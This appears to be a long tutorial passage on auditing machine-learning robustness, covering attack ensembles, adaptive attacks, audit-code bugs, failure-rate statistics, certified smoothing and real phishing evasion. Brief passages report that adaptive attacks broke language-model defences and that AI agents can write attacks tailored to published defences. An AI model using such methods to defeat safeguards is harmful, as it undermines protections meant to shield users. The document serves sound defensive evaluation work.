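An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail on it. The searches are deliberately different, so a weakness in one is unlikely to affect all the others. The results below cover four models that classify small colour photographs: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a defence by Pang and colleagues, another by Chan and colleagues, and k-Winners-Take-All. The last keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended the resulting jumps to make gradients useless.

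| Accuracy | Mądry | Pang | Chan | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 87.14% | 93.52% | 93.79% | 79.28% |
| After Auto-PGD, usual loss | 44.75% | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
| After Auto-PGD, score-based loss | 44.28% | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| After FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| After Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
| After all four | 44.04% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |
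| In the original paper | 47.04% | 31.4% | 15.5% | 52.4% |

The three gradient searches give similar results for Mądry and colleagues' network but very different ones for the other three models. FAB found no errors in k-Winners-Take-All, so a tester who used only FAB would have called that model perfectly resistant to attack. Square Attack found the most errors in it, although it uses less information and should be weaker.

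Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 that don't use randomness, 48 had a lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the model's developers had obtained with a search that used far more computation.

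### Why a fixed set of searches is not enough

An adaptive attack is a search designed with knowledge of the defence it is testing. By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences were trying adaptive attacks on their own work, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported the results for all of them. They circumvented every one, and most were no more robust than an ordinary model. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

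Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose the defences at random, so their results don't prove that every defence of that period would fail. But they do show that a developer's adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and used it on their own without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers'. They read each paper and its code, guessed which part the defence depended on, wrote a loss function to target that part, and revised the attack when it failed.

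One effective method against defences that try to detect adversarial examples uses an ordinary photograph from another category. The tester alters the original image until it produces signals inside the network similar to those the photograph produces. The classifier then gives the wrong category, and a detector that examines those signals is unlikely to flag the image. AutoAttack can't do this because it searches only for a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy of theirs would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

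AutoAttack can also miss errors in models that have no unusual parts. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of searches by repeatedly adding the one that finds the most new errors per step. The program could choose from AutoAttack's searches and others. Without further tuning, the resulting sets produced the lowest robust accuracy then known for 29 of 45 leading defences.

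Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most defences. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against types of change that weren't in the training, and tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, proofs and practical robustness.

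Developers of defences for language models have been repeating the earlier mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated and human attackers fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences. Many developers had tested their work only with standard attacks not adapted to their defences, which the paper describes as worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier. An auditor testing a text filter therefore has even more reason to distrust the developer's own figures.

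### Checks an auditor can run

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of a search that isn't working properly. An auditor can test for each of them and add a check on the number of steps:

| Check | What a working search does | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the budget | Succeeds on every image | The search is broken or the gradients are useless, so a low success rate within the budget is not evidence of robustness |
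| Raise the budget in stages | Finds clearly more errors | The search is stuck, and the budget isn't what limits it |
| Multiply the number of steps | Stops finding new errors | The search was unfinished, and the true robust accuracy is lower |
| Compare one step with many | Finds more errors with many steps | The longer search is getting stuck near its starting point |
| Compare white-box with black-box search | Finds at least as many errors with white-box access | The gradients are misleading, and the auditor needs an adaptive attack |
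| Try 100,000 random changes on images that survived | Leaves none for random changes to find | Errors are common nearby, and the gradient search has missed them |

The first check works because, with no limit on how much the image can change, the tester can turn a photograph of a stop sign into any picture, including one of a speed-limit sign. If the search still can't change the classifier's answer, the search must be faulty.

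The check on steps can decide whether a product passes. Under the carmaker's specification, the classifier passes if stickers cause at most 60 new errors in the 960 photographs it read correctly. Suppose the auditor finds 41 errors after 100 steps, 58 after 1,000 and 66 after 10,000 (all invented). The classifier would pass if the auditor stopped at 1,000 steps but fail at 10,000. The count is still rising, so 66 is only a lower limit on the number of errors stickers can cause.

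A failure count that has stopped rising may only mean that this particular search can't find more. Croce and Hein ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with several fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off each time, but Auto-PGD reached a higher loss. The auditor should try a different loss and a different kind of search before concluding that nothing is left to find.

If a black-box search finds slightly more errors than a gradient search, that doesn't prove someone designed the model to mask its gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack, a black-box search, and 90.57% under Auto-PGD, which uses gradients. The auditor should still count the extra errors, regardless of why the gradient search missed them.

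It also makes sense to run the audit's code on a model whose robust accuracy other people have measured. If the code gives a robust accuracy of 60% for Mądry and colleagues' colour-photograph network, instead of about 44%, the auditor should fix the code before testing the client's model.

A failed check casts doubt only on the images the search reported as robust, not on the errors it found. Athalye and colleagues warn that their symptoms may not reveal every case of masking, so a search that passes every check may still have missed errors.

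### AI agents as auditors

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, so several researchers have tried giving the work to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can break published defences for image classifiers. An agent receives the paper and the code and must produce images that fool the defended model. The benchmark has 51 real implementations from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten the code to make it easy to analyse.

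| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents were almost equally good at the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Someone comparing only their exercise scores would have missed this difference. The real code was messier and less well documented than the exercise code. Some of the real defences also had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. However, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an early agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its success rate.

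These figures are too old to show what agents can do now. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public collection of run logs, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the benchmark's published results don't cover 2026 models. Newer agents probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could study existing attacks on language models devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that coding assistants could read a text defence's code and write attacks tailored to it.

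Carrying out a written audit plan is easier than inventing an attack. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a model that predicts patients' outcomes or diagnoses, a set of patient data and instructions for four security tests. The agents had to write all the code and a report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 18 of its runs, at a total cost of $12, and GPT-4.1 did the same for $8. The older GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. Its failures included an arithmetic mistake in the final score and an empty report file.

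A perfect score here means that the agent followed the plan, even if the plan was weak. One of the four tests applied the one-step gradient method through a surrogate model. A single step is a weak search, so an agent could run this test flawlessly and still miss many errors. An auditor who delegates work to an agent still has to decide how strong the search must be, and can ask the agent to run the checks above.

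### Errors in the audit's own code

A strong search can also give a wrong result because of a programming error. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the errors they made while checking five safety benchmarks with two language models. They altered the benchmark questions and looked at whether the scores changed when they should. Several errors produced numbers that looked publishable:

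| What the numbers seemed to show | What was really happening |
|---|---|
| Relabelling the answer options made no difference | On two benchmarks, the scoring code never received the new labels |
| A model got most questions wrong | The program could read only 44% of its answers and marked the rest wrong |
| A model was 99% free of stereotypes | The program counted the stereotyped sentence as the right answer |
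| A model scored 100% for truthfulness | The correct options always came first, which favours any model that prefers the first option |
| Rewording a question had exactly no effect | The program looked only at the 50 most likely words, which usually included neither answer |

Li and colleagues checked whether their changes reached the model, but they checked the wrong part of the code. The check suggested that at most 1.8% of the relabelled questions were unchanged, but the scoring code had ignored the new labels every time. They introduced the last error in the table themselves while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only because they inspected the raw probabilities.

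A bug in the test code can make the results of an adversarial search misleading. If the code adds a sticker to one copy of a photograph but sends the classifier another, the attack success rate will be zero and the classifier will look robust. If the labels are reversed, correct answers will be counted as failures. The auditor can catch the first error by comparing the image the classifier receives with the original, and the second by looking at a few of the reported failures.

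Some of the mistakes were in interpreting correct numbers. On a benchmark for social bias, one model's score didn't change when the questions named a different group. The benchmark might not work, or the model might treat the groups equally, and the score alone can't show which.

Li and colleagues propose that such results pass six checks before anyone treats them as confirmed. One check requires every repair to have a test that fails on the old code. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because they hadn't yet fully implemented some of the checks. They studied only their own code, so the results show that these errors happen but not how often they happen.

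They also want auditors to publish a log of every error they find in their own work, with eight items for each. Here is an invented entry for the sign audit:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | Error 3, altered image not sent |
| Date and method of discovery | 12 May, comparison of sent and original images |
| Results affected | 200 photographs of speed-limit signs |
| Symptom in the reported numbers | No sticker fooled the classifier on these signs |
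| Origin | Introduced while repairing error 2 |
| Repair and test | The code now sends the altered image, and a new test fails if the two images are identical |
| Effect on the main result | Robust accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.7% |
| Status | Fixed |

With the error, the classifier would have met the carmaker's 90% requirement. A client who saw only the final 88.7% could not know that the audit had nearly passed the classifier, or that the auditor's repairs had caused the problem.

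## Estimating failure rates and interpreting a clean result

The share of inputs that fail in an adversarial search can be thousands of times the failure rate in use. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) simulated a self-driving car on a highway among other cars trained to provoke accidents. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives. In simulated ordinary traffic, the same car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives, so the adversarial crash rate was about 20,000 times the ordinary one.

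The rate in use depends on two things for each situation the system meets:

failure rate in use = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the system fails in it)

A search for failures tells the auditor something about the second factor and nothing about the first.

### The rule of three

If a random sample of n real cases contains no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

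The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n cases. If each case fails with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the sample would have contained at least one failure more than 95% of the time. An auditor who tests 1,000 random photographs of signs without an error can therefore put the error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten cases.

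Measuring rare failures requires very large samples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, use Michigan crash data to put the average human driver's rate at 3 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than that. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of doing so, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. The required distance is longer if only serious crashes count or if the client wants a precise rate. Feng and colleagues cite estimates of hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

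The rule of three doesn't apply to inputs that someone has chosen. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, it requires independent trials with the same probability of failure. If an auditor photographs 1,000 signs in summer and the classifier reads them all correctly, the rule would put the error rate below 0.3%. But if 2% of the signs in use have snow on them and the classifier misreads half of those, the real rate is at least 1%. Similarly, 10,000 search steps on one photograph don't count as 10,000 trials, because each step starts from the result of the last.

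If the chosen inputs were harder for this classifier than ordinary ones, that would be a good reason to think the limit on the failure rate still holds. Usually, though, the auditor has only guessed that they were harder, and classifiers also fail on inputs that look easy to people.

The carmaker's sticker test does satisfy the conditions, because the auditor runs the same search on each of 1,000 randomly drawn photographs and each photograph is one trial. If the search fails on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar photographs. A better search might succeed on many more.

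### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate how often the system fails in real use. The tester makes rare situations common in the test, then weights each failure to correct for this. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 real cases and the system fails in 30% of them, it contributes 3 failures per 100,000 real cases, however many times the tester tried it.

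Here is an invented test of a sign classifier, with 1,000 photographs for each situation:

| Situation | Share of signs in use | Errors in 1,000 tests | Contribution per 100,000 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half covered by snow | 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3 |
| Low sun behind the sign | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| All others | 9,989 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier failed in 320 of 3,000 tests (10.7%), but its estimated error rate in use is 5 per 100,000, about 2,000 times lower.

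The general formula gives each test input x a weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the input's probability in use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights, divided by the number of tests. Snow-covered signs make up a third of the test and a ten-thousandth of the signs in use, so each of their failures has a weight of 0.0003. The 300 failures add up to 0.09, and dividing by 3,000 tests gives 0.00003, or 3 per 100,000.

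The zero in the last row is based on 1,000 ordinary signs without an error. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%, which would contribute about 300 failures per 100,000 signs, far more than the total estimate of 5. To lower that limit to 5 per 100,000, the auditor would need to test about 60,000 ordinary signs without finding an error. Concentrating on rare situations saves effort only if the auditor has good evidence that the system seldom fails elsewhere.

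### Speeding up driving tests

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives. Most of the surrounding cars behaved like the human drivers in large collections of driving data from Michigan. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that one nearby car would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. If the move has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. When a second move in the same drive gets the same boost, the weights multiply and the crash counts as a millionth.

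Training this network was difficult because hardly any moments in a drive affect whether a crash happens. The researchers solved the problem by discarding the others, which made up more than 99% of the training data. They then counted the drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Drives needed in ordinary traffic | Drives needed with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
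| Simulated car, a roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the highway simulation, estimating the crash rate to within 30% would take 190 million drives in ordinary traffic, because that margin requires about 30 crashes. The speed-up in testing was much larger on the test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones, than in simulation. But the researchers used simpler models of human driving for the track tests, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

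To check the method, they also ran 234 million simulated highway drives in ordinary traffic. The weighted crash rate agreed with the result, within the test's modest precision. At the measured rate, 234 million drives produce only about 37 crashes, so the test could have missed an error of a quarter in the weighted rate.

The estimate is correct on average only if the test gives some chance to every sequence of events that could cause a crash. Weighting the results cannot account for a sequence that has no chance of appearing. Feng and colleagues saw a related problem when they let the network learn from the traffic it was controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate was too low. Such training can steer the traffic away from whole types of crash. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that kept trying other moves.

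The natural probabilities also have to be right. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their simulated ordinary traffic. Whether it equals the rate on real roads depends on their traffic model, which covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather. The cars on the test tracks also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests couldn't reveal failures to detect other cars.

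### A crash rate and ten clean cases from one audit

Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, used the same approach for a third-party assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. They simulated about 3,500 laps of a test site in Michigan and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Unlike the similar figure of 3.21 crashes per 1,000 drives in the earlier study, this one already includes the weights, so it estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

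A companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describes the traffic model. Simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. This close match is weak evidence for the model because the researchers had tuned it to match. The match also can't show how people would react to a car that behaves oddly, as Autoware did when it stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light.

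The software received the true positions of all objects, so the crash rate excludes crashes that detection errors would cause. An auditor could learn almost nothing from it about a pedestrian detector.

The assessment also included a set of chosen cases. Autoware collided in 79% of those with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and in 2.6% of those with an unprotected left turn. The researchers don't present these percentages as crash rates, because they chose how many hard cases to include.

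Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a real track. It passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, ten passes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers present the trial as a demonstration that their method works on a commercial car, not as a full assessment.

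They generalise from chosen cases by arguing that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They cover the range of cases with overlapping neighbourhoods, which are smaller where the cases are harder, and calculate a confidence level from the coverage. In their worked example of a car cutting in, they assume no hidden failures near a passed case. A 95% confidence level from this method therefore depends partly on an assumption, unlike the 95% in the rule of three, which comes from random sampling. One of their own findings counts against the assumption. Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in a very specific position, and a test with that car slightly further away would have passed.

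### Testing whether any group does badly

Auditors often choose each test based on the last result and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when used this way, because an auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case for long enough will eventually reject even a sound model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that remain valid however the auditor chooses groups of inputs and whenever the auditor stops.

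They set up two opposing hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that every group above a certain size, such as 5% of all inputs, has an accuracy of at least q.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will find a group with an accuracy below q within a set number of cases, and will stay on such groups from then on.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor picks a group, draws a random input from it and checks the model's answer. Suppose q is 0.9 and the auditor suspects that some group has an accuracy of only 0.7. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by the answer's probability at 0.7 accuracy divided by its probability at 0.9:

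- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

The auditor rejects the model's hypothesis when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false accusation. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. Three wrong answers in a row give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is enough. If a right answer comes after the first wrong one, the evidence goes from 3 to 2.33, then 7, then 21, which is still just enough. With two right answers and three wrong ones, it reaches only 16.3.

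The product works like a gambler's money. If the group's accuracy is 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, whatever the strategy, so the auditor can switch groups and stop at any time.

The choice of 0.7 affects what the test can find. If a group's accuracy is 70%, the evidence typically reaches the limit after about 20 cases. If it is 85%, which also violates the hypothesis, the evidence tends to shrink. With these settings, the test will usually miss groups with accuracy between about 81% and 90%. Zhou and colleagues also offer versions that adjust the alternative as results come in or allow for a slow start, and the version that does both worked best in their experiments.

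In one experiment, a language model extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With a threshold of 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In another experiment, which simulated errors on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

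### Random draws and crafted inputs

The auditor may choose the group for any reason, but must draw inputs from it at random, in the proportions found in use. Suppose the classifier reads 95% of snow-covered signs correctly. An auditor who looks for difficult ones could easily find three errors in a row, reach 27 and wrongly conclude that the group's accuracy is below 90%. Crafted inputs are not random draws at all, because the auditor made them to cause errors.

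Adversarial search can still suggest which group to test. If templates reveal that a toxicity classifier flags comments objecting to insults, the auditor can collect real objections from the site, sample them at random and start the evidence at 1, without counting the original templates.

Sometimes no real inputs exist yet, and the auditor has to generate them. Zhou and colleagues advise stating the conclusion in terms of the generator. A weak group found this way may make up much less than the 5% minimum in real use, and finding none supports a conclusion only about the generator's version of the population.

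### When passing supports a general claim

To pass the model, the auditor has to reject the auditor's hypothesis, which takes longer. No valid test can reject it with useful power before the set number of cases has been run, because the search might still be about to find a failure. After that, the auditor starts a new running product that measures the evidence against the hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.97, each right answer multiplies the product by 1.08 and each wrong one by 0.3. Reaching 20 takes about 40 right answers in a row, and one wrong answer cancels about 16 right ones.

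Passing means only that this auditor's search didn't settle on a weak group. In the simulated experiments, auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed models that had a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the search is certain to end up on a weak group whenever one exists, passing supports the general claim that no sizeable group falls below the threshold. Even then, the claim about the search and the general claim become equivalent only as the number of cases grows without limit. A real audit can approach this by combining expert guesses with a method that keeps exploring the whole population.

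The general claim is also stronger than it sounds, because "every group" literally includes any collection of inputs, even one assembled from the model's own errors. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and is wrong on 0.6% of all inputs. A group containing 5% of inputs could include all those errors, and accuracy in that group would be only 88%. To guarantee 90% accuracy in every group of at least 5%, the classifier's overall error rate would have to be 0.5% or less. A client who cares only about recognisable groups, such as signs in snow, should list them in the specification.

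Some audits will end without either verdict. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested whether classifiers treated two groups of people equally, within a set tolerance. They drew inputs in random order from a fixed pool and stopped when the evidence was strong enough. When a model's disparity was close to the tolerance, the test often used up all the queries without a result. An auditor should report that outcome as inconclusive, because the test may have been too short to detect a violation.

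### Certificates from randomised smoothing

All the methods so far leave open the possibility that a better search would succeed. Certified robustness removes it for particular inputs by proving that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. Randomised smoothing is a way to get such proofs for large networks, and it works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
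2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is again the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

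The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve below a value. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, a change of 0.25 can lower the probability no further than 0.84, so the label remains the most common. A change of 0.5 could lower it to one half, so the certificate covers only changes smaller than 0.5.

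The rule of three applies here because the noise is random. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.86. A million copies would increase it only to 1.13, so a much larger radius requires more noise, which obscures the picture and lowers accuracy.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published this form of the certificate in 2019 and measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet photographs. With σ = 0.25, their classifier was 67% accurate on unaltered photographs, about nine points below an ordinary network of the same design. It gave a correct answer certified up to 0.5 on 49% of photographs. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and the classifier gave a correct answer certified up to 2.0 on only 19% of photographs. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini raised the share certified up to 0.5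 from 49% to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

A radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a photograph, it allows each to change by about a third of a brightness step. Covering the 4/255 budget discussed earlier would require a radius of about 6. A sticker that turns a ten-by-ten-pixel square from white to black makes a change of size 17 or so, so these certificates don't cover it.

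The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a product that runs the original network once per image to save time. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the certified range. It also covers only the photographs tested. If they are a random sample, the auditor can estimate what share of similar photographs would get a certificate, but each new photograph still needs its own calculation.

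### How much a clean search should change a client's mind

Without a proof, the value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a client starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some permitted sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. If the search would find such a sticker 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to

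(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls just to 15%.

Auditors rarely know these detection rates. They can estimate them by running the search on other classifiers with known failures, or by training a classifier with hidden flaws and asking a colleague to find them. The estimate will be too high if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Still, reporting that the search found 18 of 20 planted flaws is more useful than reporting only the number of search steps.

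### Wording a clean result

Each kind of evidence supports a different statement. The results in this table are invented, except for the ten driving cases:

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| No errors on 1,000 random photographs | "With 95% confidence, the error rate on similar photographs is below 0.3%." | "The classifier makes no errors." |
| A sticker search failed on all 1,000 | "With 95% confidence, this search would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar photographs." | "Stickers can't fool the classifier." |
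| A car passed ten chosen cases | "The car avoided a collision in these ten cases." | "The car handles left turns safely." |
| A weighted simulation gave a low crash rate | "The estimated rate applies to this traffic model and excludes detection errors." | "The car will crash this rarely on the road." |
| A search for weak groups ended in a pass | "This search did not settle on a group below 90% accuracy." | "Every group has at least 90% accuracy." |
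| Certificates up to 0.5 for 600 of 1,000 photographs | "For these 600, no change smaller than 0.5 alters the smoothed classifier's answer, except for a stated small chance of error in each certificate." | "The classifier is 60% robust to attack." |

The statement also needs a version number and a date. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that tests before release can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in use, because its inputs and users' behaviour change. A 0.3% limit on the failure rate, estimated from last year's road footage, doesn't apply in a country with different signs.

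For the carmaker's classifier, a defensible clean result might read as follows:

> We tested version 3.2 of the classifier on 1,000 daytime photographs drawn at random from the carmaker's 2026 road footage, and it read all of them correctly. Using the classifier's weights and up to 10,000 steps per photograph, we found no sticker within the agreed limits that caused an error. With 95% confidence, the same search would find one for fewer than 0.3% of similar photographs. The search found 18 of 20 flaws that a colleague had planted in other classifiers. We did not test signs at night, larger stickers or the rest of the car's software, and a different search might find errors that ours missed.

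The carmaker may want to shorten this to "independently tested and found robust" for an advertisement. The auditor can prevent that with a contract that requires anyone quoting the result to include the limits on the stickers, photographs and search.

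## Comparing test findings with failures seen in use

A careful auditor can confirm every finding and still have tested for errors that seldom occur in use. Checking for this requires comparing the audit's findings with failures after release. For hostile use, most of the evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals build web pages that imitate a bank or an email service to collect passwords. These criminals have an obvious motive to fool classifiers. For ordinary use, the evidence comes from unaltered photographs and accidents.

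### What phishers change

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to compare a web page's appearance with that of known brands' real pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages.

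Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to infer how each phisher had avoided detection. Some pages used several tricks:

| Apparent trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
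| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Nobody needs a gradient to stretch a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such tricks are decades old.

Later papers describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, which is a little too strong, because the company sent them to human experts for checking. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that works in a similar way. It blocks a page if its confidence that the page is phishing is high, accepts the page as harmless if that confidence is low, and queues anything in between for manual inspection. If the detector in the first study did the same, its uncertain pages would exclude the most successful evasions. A page optimised with gradients might score low enough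 to pass as harmless, and no researcher would have seen it.

### Half a million phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested a much larger sample on published research models instead of a commercial product. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages between July 2021 and July 2023 and, for each of six detectors, inspected 1,000 pages it had missed. For Phishpedia, which recognises brands by their logos, 73.6% of the missed pages differed visibly from the genuine brand, such as by having a new background behind the logo. The most common difference was an outdated logo (19.4%).

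A phisher who used an outdated logo may have copied an old page without intending to trick the detector. The detector's collection of logos was also out of date. When the researchers added 103 pictures to the 3,064 the detector used for comparison and retrained it, detection of phishing pages for known brands rose from 74.46% to 87.97%. An auditor could have found this weakness by checking the collection against the brands' current websites.

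On most of the remaining missed pages, the logo closely resembled the real one. Ji and colleagues examined 206 such pages for Phishpedia and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83. They suggest that some attackers may be adjusting logos to score just below such thresholds. That is possible, but every missed page in this group scored below the threshold by definition, and attackers had little reason to adjust a page to evade a research model.

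They also altered logos themselves and paired the resulting pages with misspelled web addresses, such as "faceb00k". These are some of the results for Phishpedia:

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| One-step gradient method | 59.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% |
| Switching between capital and small letters | 35.6% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| New colours | 17.9% |
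| Removal | 11.4% |

Rotating or rescaling the logo made little difference. The gradient methods might have done better with a larger budget or a search tailored to Phishpedia. Still, an auditor who tried only faint pixel changes would have missed the changes that took the least effort and did the most damage, including several that real phishers use.

### Whether the altered pages still fool people

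A phishing page has to fool its victim as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed each of 470 people screenshots of 15 login pages and asked which were phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones. The other half saw genuine pages, real evasive phishing pages from the set of 100, and pages the researchers had altered to fool a detector they had trained.

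| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real pages that had evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: typing errors added | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |

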